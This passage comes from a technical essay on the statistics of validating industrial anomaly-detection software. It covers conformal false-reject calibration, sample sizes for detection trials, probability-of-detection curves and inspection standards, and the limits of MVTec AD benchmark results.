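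They also give the spread of the actual false-reject rate across calibration sets. If the scores have no ties, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *l* and *n* + 1 − *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. In the example *l* is 10, so the rate averages 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%. The spread relative to the target shrinks roughly as 1/√(*n*α), so lower targets need more parts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes 1,000 calibration examples as enough for most purposes, but its illustration uses a target of 10%, where the actual rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, the standard deviation is nearly a third of the target.

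A *tolerance limit* gives a guarantee for the one threshold in use. The engineer picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and sets the threshold high enough that the false-reject rate would be within the target for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates both guarantees to earlier statistical work, which distinguished limits that hold on average from limits that hold with stated confidence.

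The two guarantees use the same scores and differ only in which score becomes the threshold. With 1,000 parts and a 1% target, 95% confidence requires the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. This lowers the average false-reject rate to about 0.5%, but it also lowers the detection rate. Up to one calibration set in twenty may still produce a threshold that exceeds the target false-reject rate. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration*, for instance, one threshold with a 10% target rejected 12.3% of 786 new good parts.

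The stated confidence applies only if the engineer decides which score will set the threshold before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues provide a more cautious bound that covers every threshold at once, so engineers can try several and keep the one they like. With 1,000 good parts, 90% confidence and a threshold at the highest score, the engineer can claim a false alarm rate of at most 0.23% if the threshold was chosen in advance, or 0.46% under the more cautious bound.

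Sharing one calibration set also links the errors on different parts, which matters if a factory combines many p-values to test whether a whole delivery looks unusual. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. If the delivery has three times as many parts as a large calibration set, the actual rate averages 20.5%, and for the worst tenth of calibration sets it is above 71.7%. They give a correction for the average rate.

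### How many good parts a claim needs

Placing the threshold at the highest calibration score supports the lowest claim. Let *q* be the score that a share α of all good parts exceeds. The false-reject rate is above α only if the threshold is below *q*, which happens only if all *n* calibration scores are below *q*. Each is below *q* with probability 1 − α. If the parts are independent, all of them are with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The confidence that the false-reject rate is at most α is therefore

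1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, (1 − α)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), or roughly 3/α. The table gives the exact values of *n*, along with the confidence that 150 parts provide.

| Claimed false-reject rate | Good parts needed for 95% confidence | Confidence with 150 good parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99.95% |
| 2% | 149 | 95.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 77.9% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 52.9% |
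| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13.9% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5% |

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* calculates that, with 150 good parts, the lowest false-reject rate that can be claimed with 95% confidence is 1.98%. A better detector does not change this number, because the formula does not depend on the detector. The last row matters for the factory with 100 defective parts per million, where half the rejects would be defective only if the false-reject rate fell to about 0.01%. Showing that it had would take about 30,000 good parts.

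A threshold set at the highest calibration score depends on a single part. If a defective part is in the calibration set by mistake, its score may become the threshold, and similar defects will then pass. With more calibration parts, the engineer can ignore the highest scores. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of good parts will score above the threshold, the engineer needs 473 parts to use the second-highest score and 628 to use the third-highest.

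Good parts alone are also enough to guarantee that at most a share α of the rejects are good, although only on average. Bates and colleagues prove this for the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which ranks the p-values of a whole batch of *m* parts. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th lowest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and rejects the *k* parts with the lowest p-values.

If the factory applies this to a million parts with α at 50%, and the detector ranks all 100 defects at the top, the factory would reject about 200 parts. Those rejections require p-values of 0.0001 or less, and so at least 9,999 calibration parts. The factory would also have to hold all million parts until the last one had a score. The guarantee does not limit missed defects, since a line that rejects nothing satisfies it.

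### Why parts from one batch count for less

Parts from one batch share material, tool wear and lighting, so their scores tend to be similar. In the extreme case, the score depends only on the batch, and 300 parts from one batch amount to a single observation. The confidence in a 1% claim is then 1 − 0.99, or 1%, whereas the table gives 95% for 299 independent parts. If the 300 parts come from ten such batches, the confidence is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

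Real batches lie in between. As a rough guide, survey statisticians divide the number of parts by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of parts per batch and ρ is the correlation between parts in the same batch. With ten batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, 300 parts are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, which give about 36% confidence in a 1% claim.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* recommends calibrating on independent units, which may be batches, tool settings or physical specimens. On the vial line, repeated photographs of a strip do not count as separate strips, and strips from one production run may not count separately either. One simple solution is to take one part at random from each of 299 batches. The resulting 1% claim is still an average over batches, so it would be true even if 95 batches in a hundred had no false rejects and the other five had 20% of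 their good parts rejected.

A line can meet its overall target for false rejects and still reject too many good parts of one variant. If 90% of good parts are matt and 10% glossy, rejecting no matt parts and a tenth of the glossy ones meets a 1% target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to prevent this by calibrating each group separately. Each variant then needs its own 299 parts, so a product with ten variants needs 2,990.

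A distribution shift also breaks exchangeability, and the calibration scores cannot show whether one has happened.

### Why there is no such bound for missed defects

For any detector and threshold, the line accepts some region of images, which includes those of nearly all good parts. If every defect the factory produces gives an image inside this region, the detection rate is zero. The manufacturer cannot discover this from the calibration set, which contains only good parts and would be the same if the defects were large, obvious cracks.

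Such defects need not be exotic. The part with two red connectors and the casting with an internal crack are both examples.

No formula can give a useful lower limit for the detection rate from the scores of good parts alone. Suppose a formula returns a lower limit that is correct with 95% confidence. Two factories make identical good parts and use the same detector. In the first, the defects are obvious and the detector catches them all. In the second, every defect lies well inside the accepted region, so the detection rate is zero and the formula must return zero at least 95% of the time. It must return zero just as often in the first factory, because it receives the same kind of data there.

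### A ceiling on the detection rate

How well any detector can do depends on how much the images of good and defective parts differ. Let *P* be the distribution of images of good parts and *Q* the distribution of images of defective ones. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of images:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over sets *A* of |*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|

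It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let *R* be the set of images that the line rejects. The detection rate is *Q*(*R*) and the false-reject rate is *P*(*R*). Since *R* is one of the sets *A*,

detection rate − false-reject rate = *Q*(*R*) − *P*(*R*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-reject rate plus the total variation distance.

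Suppose 60% of a foundry's defects are internal cracks, whose photographs look exactly like those of good castings, and the other 40% are surface defects that never resemble a good casting. The total variation distance between photographs of good and defective castings is then 0.4, so at a false-reject rate of 1%, no software can detect more than 41% of the defects from these photographs. The exact maximum is 40.6%, because the line rejects internally cracked castings at the same 1% rate as good ones. Detecting 98% at that false-reject rate would require a distance of at least 0.97.

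Shrinking a photograph or converting it into descriptors can reduce this distance but never increase it. A sharper camera or an X-ray machine can raise the ceiling because it captures more information about the part.

A high ceiling does not ensure a high detection rate. The best images to reject are those much more common among defective parts than among good ones. Identifying them requires images of defective parts, as does estimating the distance.

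The same inequality limits how much a distribution shift in good parts can raise the false-reject rate. If the distance between the old and new images of good parts is 0.05, a false-reject rate of 1% can rise to at most 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates give a related bound for calibration data collected while conditions drift. Their bound adds at most twice a weighted average of the distances to the rate, but they note that nobody knows these distances exactly in advance.

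### Why low density does not define a defect

Normalizing flows seem to offer a natural choice of what to reject, namely the images with the lowest probability density. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this can fail even if the model knows the density exactly. Density depends on how one writes the data down. If an invertible function *f* converts *x* into new coordinates, the density becomes

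*p*′(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |det *J*(*x*)|

where |det *J*(*x*)| is the same correction for a change in volume as in a normalizing flow. Stretching the space around *x* lowers the density and squeezing it raises the density.

The way a camera stores brightness can change which parts look anomalous. Let *x* be the brightness of a part, between 0 and 1, and let good parts have density 2*x*. A dark part at 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one at 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark part looks more anomalous. If the camera stores *x*² instead, every value has density 1 and neither part looks more anomalous than the other. If it stores *x*⁴, the dark part has density 50 and the bright one 0.62, so the bright part looks more anomalous. The parts are the same in all three cases, and anyone could recover *x* from the stored value.

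Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score. The change they construct stretches or squeezes just one coordinate. The proof requires only that the original density be positive on a convex region.

Choosing coordinates in which good parts follow a standard Gaussian does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a further change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point without changing the overall distribution. It does this by twisting a small region so that the two points trade places.

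They also give an example in ordinary pixel colours, with a few white pixels among thousands of nearly black ones. The white pixels fall within a tiny range of colours, while the nearly black ones spread over a range a thousand times larger, so both have the same density, even though most people would call the white pixels anomalous. The lowest density belongs to a shade of dark grey that hardly anyone would notice.

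Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers do not choose coordinates to mislead their own detector, but point out that camera tuning, image processing and shrinking images all change the coordinates for reasons unrelated to defects. Their argument allows that a flow may work well on a particular product. That success would depend partly on the representation happening to place the product's defects in low-density regions, which good parts cannot confirm. Distances in a memory bank also depend on the representation. The conformal bound on false rejects holds for any score, so it holds whatever representation is used.

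Dividing the density of good parts by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, since a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. The second density has to describe how anomalies are distributed, which Le Lan and Dinh call an explicit guess. They cite an interpretation in which the usual density score is already such a ratio, with anomalies assumed to be spread uniformly over the chosen coordinates. The synthetic defects in DRÆM and GLASS can be seen as another guess, and engineers can at least look at examples of it.

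### When a detector can learn from good parts

A single detector's failure would matter less if some other training method worked whatever the defects were. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such a method exists. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model learned from, and one-class inspection is the special case with a single class of normal inputs. The paper calls the task learnable for a family of situations if one algorithm, using only normal data, gets close to the lowest error its type of detector can achieve. The algorithm must do this in every situation in the family, at a rate that depends only on the amount of data.

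If the family contains every possible pair of good and defective distributions, the task is not learnable for any nontrivial type of detector. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning images that both good and defective parts can produce. Suppose a faint mark appears on 1% of good parts and 50% of defective ones, and both kinds of error count equally. Rejecting marked parts reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 2% of all parts are defective. An algorithm trained only on good parts cannot determine which choice is better, because the defect rate cannot be inferred from good parts alone. For the common neural-network detectors in the one-class analysis, a single overlapping pair in the family makes the task unlearnable when the defect rate is unknown.

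Removing the overlap is not enough, because Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for detectors with a finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a type of detector can fit. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension ensures that enough labelled examples lead to a good classifier. That guarantee fails here because the training examples include no defects. They prove similar results for the AUROC, so the difficulty remains even when no threshold has to be chosen.

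Without overlap, a sufficiently large neural network can still learn the task if the number of possible images is finite, as it is for digital images. But a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels with 256 levels can take more than 10 to the power of 120,000 forms, so this result does not help a factory decide how many parts to collect.

Other positive results need assumptions about the defects. One assumes that some detector of the chosen type makes no errors, and that the good and defective images together fill a known, bounded region without being too concentrated anywhere. Defects then cannot be concentrated in a tiny space that the good parts leave almost empty. With *n* good parts, the error falls at nearly the rate 1/√*n*, so halving it takes roughly four times as many.

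Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the theory too pessimistic compared with how well detectors work in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the situation. Even then, a lack of overlap between good and defective parts does not guarantee that a detector can be learned. In their counterexample, a single number between 0 and 1 can stand for the image. All defects share one value, and a perfect detector rejects only that value. A finite sample of good parts leaves gaps between its values, and nothing shows which gap contains the defects. Rejecting values in every gap would reject too many good parts, but accepting them all would pass every defect.

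They then identify assumptions that make learning possible:

| Assumption about the images | Can a detector learn from good parts alone? |
|---|---|
| Good and defective images do not overlap | Not in general |
| Every defective image is farther than a known distance τ from every good one | Yes. A limit on the spread of good images also gives a sample size in advance |
| No overlap, and the density of good or defective images changes only gradually, with known limits | Yes. A limit on the spread of good images also gives a sample size in advance |
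| No overlap, good images form a convex set, and their distribution has a density | Yes, but there is no sample size that works for every case |

### Testing the assumptions

The impossibility proofs cover the worst case, in which defects can take whatever form the software is least able to detect. Real defects come from worn tools, dirt and bad material, not from anyone trying to fool the software, so a manufacturer can reasonably argue that its own are easier to detect. A guarantee based on this argument has to specify what makes them easier.

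The most useful assumption for a memory bank is that every defect lies more than a known distance τ from every good training image. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts a new image only if it lies within τ of a good training image, so under this assumption it detects every defect, even with a small training set. Adding more good parts to the training set reduces the false-reject rate. Fang and colleagues likewise find that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds when such a gap exists and the images occupy a suitably bounded space.

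For PatchCore, the assumption would be that every defect produces at least one patch farther than τ from every possible good patch. An engineer could then set the threshold at τ and measure the false-reject rate on the calibration parts. Measuring the rate directly also avoids the need to fix a sample size in advance, which can be enormous. If good descriptors of 448 numbers filled a ball of radius 2τ, covering it would take at least 2⁴⁴⁸ balls of radius τ, a number with 135 digits. Real good parts probably occupy far less of the space.

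Good parts alone cannot establish τ, because they show how far apart good patches are but not how far a defect is from them. The two red connectors are at distance 0, and a scratch that fades when the software shrinks the photograph may be close to 0. Conventional calibration sets the threshold from the desired false-reject rate, which does not ensure that the threshold is below τ. If it is above τ, the guarantee no longer covers defects at distances between the two.

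Assuming that the density of defects changes gradually gives weaker protection. If no defects look exactly like good parts, and their density can rise only slowly with distance from good parts, then few defects can lie very close to good parts. But the manufacturer would need to know how slowly the density rises, which again requires information about defects. Convexity is easier to check because it concerns only good parts, but it often fails. It requires every blend of two good images to be good as well, and a part with a finish halfway between matt and glossy may not be good.

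A factory can also unintentionally make its remaining defects harder to detect. Suppose that, of 100 defective parts, 80 have conspicuous defects and 20 have faint ones. The software catches 95% of the conspicuous defects and 10% of the faint ones, so its detection rate is 78%. The factory then adds an earlier inspection that removes 90% of the conspicuous defects and none of the faint ones. The software now catches about 34% of the 28 defective parts that still reach it. Fewer defects escape overall, but the software's detection rate has fallen by more than half without any change to the software, the threshold or the good parts.

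Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have favourable properties. This is plausible, but a manufacturer has to show that its own defects have these properties, which requires defective parts or a sound physical account of how the defects appear in the image. With a representative sample of defective parts, the ranking argument works for them too. Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating each class separately, and doing this for defective parts would bound the share of them that the line misses.

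## Trials with known defective parts

A manufacturer can measure a detection rate by running known defective parts through the finished inspection system and counting how many it rejects. The required sample sizes are the same as for false rejects. But a line that makes 10,000 parts a day can supply 299 good parts within an hour, while 299 examples of one rare defect may take years to collect.

### What a perfect score shows

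Suppose the system detects a share *d* of all defective parts, and the trial uses *n* of them, drawn independently and at random. The system catches all *n* with probability *d*ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *d* gives the lowest detection rate that a perfect score supports with 95% confidence:

*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

When a system detects every defective part in a trial, the lower 95% confidence limit on its true detection rate is 0.899 for 28 parts and 0.902 for 29. If the true rate were below that limit, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting them all. A trial therefore needs at least 29 defective parts to support a claim of 90% detection at this confidence level.

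If the system misses one part, the calculation must use the probability of at most one miss, *d*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *d*)*d*ⁿ⁻¹. Keeping this at or below 5% takes nearly 60% more parts than a trial with no misses.

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Defective parts needed, no misses | Defective parts needed, one miss | Time to collect enough for no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 5 months |
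| 95% | 59 | 93 | 10 months |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 41 years |

The last column is for a type of defect that occurs at 20 ppm on a line making 10,000 parts every day of the year, which yields one example every five days.

Good systems often fail these trials. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook for aircraft engineers, points out that a system that catches 97.6% of cracks has only about an even chance of catching 29 out of 29. Similarly, a system that catches 99.5% of defects has a 22% chance of catching 299 out of 299.

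After one miss in 29, the handbook calls for at least 17 more cracks. But adding them only after a miss makes a weak system more likely to pass. A system that detects exactly 90% of cracks would pass the original trial 4.7% of the time, and 7.2% of the time with the extension. To keep the stated confidence, the manufacturer has to set the number of parts and permitted misses before the trial.

Testing the same parts again does not enlarge the sample. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* warns against inspecting 29 cracks twice and counting them as 58, because the sample size is the number of different cracks. Ten photographs of one scratched housing test the software on only one scratch. Twenty scratches from the same worn tool also count as fewer than twenty independent examples, and the same is true of good parts from one batch.

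### Collecting real defects

At a defect rate of 20 ppm, about 15 million parts contain 299 defective ones, and someone has to find them without relying on the software under test. If the factory collects only parts that the software has rejected, the software will score 100% in the trial, however many defective parts it misses in production.

Testing the software on parts that human inspectors rejected is better but can still mislead. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of the defects, and the software catches the same ones. The software then gets a perfect score in the trial, although it misses one defect in five. Defective parts found by X-rays, leak tests or dissection are more useful because these methods can reveal defects that both the inspectors and the software missed. Customer returns can add defects that the factory missed, but only those that customers notice and report.

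The factory will probably change its camera, lighting or product during the four years it spends collecting defective parts. It should keep the parts as well as their photographs, so that it can photograph them again with new equipment. If engineers use the collection to improve the software, they need other defective parts for the final trial.

A modest detection rate also does less harm when defects are rare. At 20 ppm, a system that detects 90% of defects lets through two defective parts per million, so a trial with 29 defective parts may be enough for a manufacturer that can accept that number. This holds only while the defect rate stays at 20 ppm.

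### Probability-of-detection curves

Non-destructive testing uses methods such as ultrasound and X-rays to look for flaws without damaging the part. Engineers have long measured how well these methods work, especially for aircraft. A single detection rate depends heavily on the sizes of the flaws in the trial, so engineers often plot the *probability of detection* (POD) against flaw size.

According to AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, NASA has qualified its suppliers' inspections with cracks of one fixed size, while the US Air Force prefers a whole curve. Fixed-size trials use the calculation above. For a curve, engineers record whether the inspection found each flaw and usually fit a logistic model:

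log( POD(*a*) / (1 − POD(*a*)) ) = β₀ + β₁ log *a*

Here *a* is the flaw size, and the fitting software chooses β₀ and β₁ to make the observed hits and misses as probable as possible. If β₁ is positive, the POD rises with size. The model fits some data better with *a* in place of log *a*.

The size at which the curve reaches 90% is *a*₉₀. Because this is an estimate, engineers also calculate its upper 95% confidence limit, *a*₉₀/₉₅, and often quote that as the size the inspection can reliably detect. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) describes this 90/95 target as accepted best practice. For aircraft, engineers decide which crack size is critical, then set the detection threshold so the inspection meets the target at that size.

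Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve for a neural network trained on labelled cracks. They used 239 photographs showing cracks of known length. At their chosen threshold, the network missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. With lengths in millimetres, they estimated β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858. The POD therefore reaches 50% at about 9 mm and 90% at about 117 mm, and the *a*₉₀/₉₅ size is larger than 117 mm.

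For cracks up to about 150 mm, the network's curve was higher than two published curves for human inspectors. This comparison probably favours the network. Kompanets and colleagues knew the crack lengths because bridge inspectors had marked them on the steel, so inspectors had already found every crack in the trial. Some training photographs also showed inspectors' marks, which the network may have learned to associate with cracks.

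Kompanets and colleagues also found that the POD rises with image resolution. To have at least 60 images at each resolution level, they added shrunken copies of the same photographs. These copies show how resolution affects detection of those cracks, but they add no new cracks to the sample.

### What the specimens have to be like

The usual reference for POD trials is the US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009). It defines the aim of a trial as finding the largest crack that the system can miss, rather than the smallest it can find. Its main recommendations are:

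- **Number of flaws:** at least 60 flawed sites if the system reports only hits and misses, or 40 if it also reports the strength of the signal.
- **Unflawed sites:** at least three times as many as flawed ones, to measure false alarms.
- **Sizes:** a range that includes flaws the system sometimes finds and sometimes misses, because flaws that it always finds or always misses say little about the curve.
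- **Resemblance to production:** specimens with the material, shape, surface finish and flaw positions of the actual parts.
- **Procedure:** the software, thresholds and working conditions planned for production, with specimens that neither the inspectors nor the system already know.

Annis and Gandossi (2012) explain in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection* that with fewer than 60 hit-or-miss results, the fitting may fail, the confidence limits may be too wide to be useful, or the detection curve may slope downwards, as if larger cracks were harder to find. They also note that realistic cracks for nuclear components can be very expensive or impossible to make, which tempts engineers to use too few.

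False alarms matter because a system that flags everything has a probability of detection (POD) of 100%, as Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*. If a trial counts every rejected defective part as a detection, it includes some false alarms that happened to occur on defective parts. The POD curve then starts near the false-reject rate at defect size zero. The logistic model with log *a*, where *a* is defect size, cannot represent this because its curve always starts at zero.

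### Applying the standards to learned software

The standards body ASTM has separate practices for the two kinds of data, E2862 for hits and misses and E3023 for signals. An anomaly score is a signal, so a factory might manage with 40 flaws, but ASTM (2021) still requires a threshold before anyone can draw a POD curve from signals. The usual analysis also assumes that the average signal rises in a straight line with flaw size, typically with both on a logarithmic scale, and that individual signals are normally distributed around this line with the same spread at every size.

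Anomaly scores may not meet these conditions. Kompanets and colleagues found that their network's confidence scores did not meet them, and analysed hits and misses instead. PatchCore bases its score on the most anomalous patch, so a scratch that crosses ten patches does not necessarily score higher than one that crosses two. For such a detector, contrast may be a better measure of a flaw's severity than length.

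*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* examines how defect area and contrast affect detection in 120 images of small point defects. Larger area and stronger contrast each made an alarm more likely, but the estimate for contrast was very uncertain. The paper does not derive a smallest detectable defect from these results.

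Koshti and colleagues describe a method for showing 90/95 detection of one flaw size with fewer than 29 flaws, and provide tables for as few as ten. The method uses each signal's strength, and assumes that the signals follow a suitable distribution and rise with flaw size. It would therefore suit an anomaly detector only if engineers had first shown that the detector's scores meet these assumptions.

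ASTM's *Standard Guide for the Qualification and Control of the Assisted Defect Recognition* (2021) covers software that helps a human inspector find defects in digital X-ray images. It excludes software that makes the final decision without human review, which may need further tests or controls. In 2024, ASTM began revising the guide to cover digital data from all test methods.

European nuclear operators, working through their inspection network ENIQ, instead combine trials on test pieces with a *technical justification*, a document that gives the evidence and reasoning for why the inspection should find the flaws in question. The justification can make up for a shortage of test pieces, although Annis and Gandossi note that the assurance it gives is usually qualitative. ENIQ published a recommended practice for machine learning, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make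 Use of Machine Learning* (2021), and added it to the list in the latest edition of its general methodology (2026).

### Natural, deliberate and computer-generated defects

Natural defects are the best test material if the sample represents what the factory produces. The Department of Defense considers parts with real flaws from service ideal, provided the selection is representative and engineers can measure the flaws. Factories rarely have enough such parts, particularly with flaws near the size where detection becomes unreliable.

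Staff can make defects of a chosen size and position by scratching, drilling or contaminating good parts. But the Department of Defense accepts machined notches only for checking whether a scan covers the whole part, not for measuring how the system responds to real fatigue cracks. In a photograph, a saw cut has sharp edges and a dark shadow, while a natural crack of the same length may be a faint grey line. Engineers can compare the anomaly scores of artificial defects with those of the few natural ones they have, and if the artificial defects score much higher, the trial is too easy.

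Computer-generated defects cost little, so trials can be much larger. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) proposes adding simulated flaws to images to test both people and software. Experimenters can then vary a flaw's orientation and position separately from its size. An ordinary POD curve averages over orientation and position, so a POD of 90% for 2 mm cracks could mean that the system catches every crack in nine orientations and none in a tenth. If stress on the part tends to produce cracks in that tenth orientation, the 90% figure is dangerously misleading.

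The confidence calculation cannot account for errors in the simulation. Catching 2,995 simulated scratches out of 2,995 supports a 99.9% detection rate for scratches from that simulator, but real ones may be harder to detect. The problem is worse when the detector was trained on defects from a similar simulator, as DRÆM and GLASS could have been. Simulated defects are therefore most useful for finding weaknesses and studying the effects of defect size or contrast, with natural defects used to check the results.

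### Why a result does not carry over to other defects

A detection rate measured in a trial applies to the mix of defects from which the trial parts came. Suppose 1% of a factory's defective parts have a type of defect that the software never detects. A random sample of 299 defective parts has a 5% chance of containing none of these, so the software could get a perfect score despite missing every defect of that type. If 0.5% of defective parts have the defect, the chance is 22%. A type that first appears after the trial cannot be in the sample, so even a perfect score is not evidence that the software will detect it.

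Success with one type of defect does not show that the software will detect another, because different defects change the image in different ways. PatchCore may catch every scratch and still give the part with two red connectors a score of 0. To claim a 99% detection rate for each of ten types, a manufacturer would need 299 examples of each, or 2,990 in all. Even within one type, detecting flaws of one size does not guarantee that the inspection will find larger ones (ASTM, 2023). Kompanets and colleagues suggest that their network may mistake very long cracks for part of the background.

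The result also depends on the detector and the imaging method. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* compares three detectors on images of small point defects from three optical systems, again with a 10% target for false rejects. PatchCore caught 13.0% to 35.0% of the defects, depending on the optical system. With one system, a detector similar to PaDiM caught 10.1% of the defects, while one that used DINOv2 caught 56.5%. The optical systems may not have photographed the same defects, so the differences between them may not be due to imaging alone.

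### Twenty out of twenty

Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, tested an inspection system for knitted fabric that runs on a computer costing about $100. An autoencoder trained on good fabric screens every image, and a second network, trained on labelled defects, examines the images it flags. The researchers generated 1,000 images of artificial defects for training but kept them out of the test, because such defects can be easier to detect than real ones. The test used 249 real images, 20 of them with defects.

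The autoencoder flagged all 20 defective images, but also 113 of the 229 good ones (49.3%). Hossen and colleagues had chosen the threshold on these same images to catch the defects. They had earlier calculated a threshold from other good images that was intended to flag about 1% of good fabric. The threshold they used was 7.7 times lower. They do not report how many defects the original threshold would have caught.

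To catch all 20 defects, the system had to flag half the good fabric. Any detector will flag 20 out of 20 if the threshold is low enough, so the perfect score alone is little evidence that this one works well. Hossen and colleagues state that the score is not an independent estimate, and they present the system as an aid to inspectors rather than a replacement.

Even a score of 20 out of 20 on fresh images would be enough to conclude only that the detection rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The trial also included four types of defect, but the study gives no separate detection rates for them. If there had been five of each, detecting all five of one type would be enough to conclude only that the rate for that type is at least 55%, with the same confidence.

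Hossen and colleagues also set the threshold using 32-bit numbers, then ran the software on the factory computer with 16-bit numbers without measuring its detection rate again. MIL-HDBK-1823A warns against this kind of difference between a trial and the intended production system. As with quantisation, the rounding could affect whether the software detects a defect close to the threshold.

### Setting the threshold with labelled defects

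An engineer can also use labelled defects to set a threshold with a guarantee, for example by placing it just below the lowest score among *n* defective parts. If a new defective part is exchangeable with these, then by the same ranking argument used for good parts, the chance that it scores below all of them is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With 20 parts, the average detection rate is at least 95.2%, and the engineer can be 95% confident that the actual rate is at least 86%.

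This is the same 86% as for a perfect score in a fresh trial, but it holds only if the engineer finishes the detector and chooses the rule before seeing the scores. Hossen and colleagues also used their 20 defective images to compare two versions of the autoencoder, so they cannot claim even the 86%. The rule may produce a threshold that rejects far too many good parts.

*Conformal risk control* extends this approach to errors that are a matter of degree. Shen and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees*, apply it to a network that marks the defective pixels in images of steel. For each labelled image, they calculate a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of defective pixels that the network misses. If *L* is the average loss over *n* calibration images, they choose a threshold for which

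(*nL* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. The method then keeps the expected loss on that image at or below α.

For whole parts, the loss can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. With 299 defective parts and a target miss rate of 1%, the formula permits two misses, because (2 + 1)/300 is exactly 1%. Claiming 99% detection with 95% confidence from the same 299 parts would require no misses. The formula gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets, as with false rejects.

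For a release decision, the loss should count missed parts rather than missed pixels. A network that misses 5% of defective pixels on average may be missing a thin rim around every defect, or one defect in twenty completely. Missing the rim is harmless if the line still rejects the part, but missing whole defects lets defective parts through.

The proof requires that the loss never rise as the engineer makes the system more sensitive. A loss based on missed defective pixels meets this requirement, because marking more pixels cannot increase the number missed. Shen and Liu also use the share of marked pixels that are not defective. This share can both rise and fall, although they state that it changes in only one direction. If the software marks a defective pixel, then a good one, then two more defective ones, the share goes from 0 to 1/2, then to 1/4. The guarantee therefore does not automatically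 apply to this loss.

Finally, the labelled defects must be exchangeable with future ones. Shen and Liu split existing image collections into calibration and test sets, so the two sets are likely to be similar. A factory has to calibrate on past defects and apply the threshold to future ones, which the past defects may no longer represent after a change of tool or supplier. At 20 ppm, collecting 299 replacements could take another four years.

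## Benchmark results and what they say about real production

Few manufacturers can spend years collecting defective parts before choosing an inspection method. Most published evidence on these methods comes from benchmarks, which are public collections of images with labelled defects. Researchers train each method on a benchmark's good images, then measure how well it separates good from defective images that were not used in training.

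### MVTec AD

*MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known benchmark, from the Munich software company MVTec. It contains 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws, and five textures, such as leather and wood. The training set has 3,629 good images. The test set has 467 good images and 1,258 defective ones, with 73 types of defect (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021, *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*).

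Baitieva and colleagues point out that people made the defects by damaging real objects in a laboratory, rather than collecting them from production. Wang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *ReinAD*, add that the objects are mostly well aligned and the defects usually obvious. Only 1.0% of the defective images have a defect that covers less than 0.1% of the picture. Many defects, such as a crack in a capsule, look wrong even to someone who has never seen an undamaged example. WinCLIP, which uses CLIP to compare images with text descriptions, reaches an AUROC of 0.918 without any good images to learn from.

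The best AUROCs on MVTec AD now exceed 0.999, which leaves almost no room to tell strong methods apart. The test set for bottles, for example, has 20 good images and 63 defective ones, or 1,260 pairs of one good and one defective bottle. At an AUROC of 0.999, the software ranks about one of those pairs wrongly.

Even perfect separation of good and defective bottles would prove little about how a method performs in a factory. If a threshold fixed in advance passed all 20 good bottles and caught all 63 defective ones, an engineer could claim with 95% confidence only that the false-reject rate is at most 13.9%. With the same confidence, the detection rate would be at least 95.4%, but only for this kind of deliberate damage.

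### The same methods on other images

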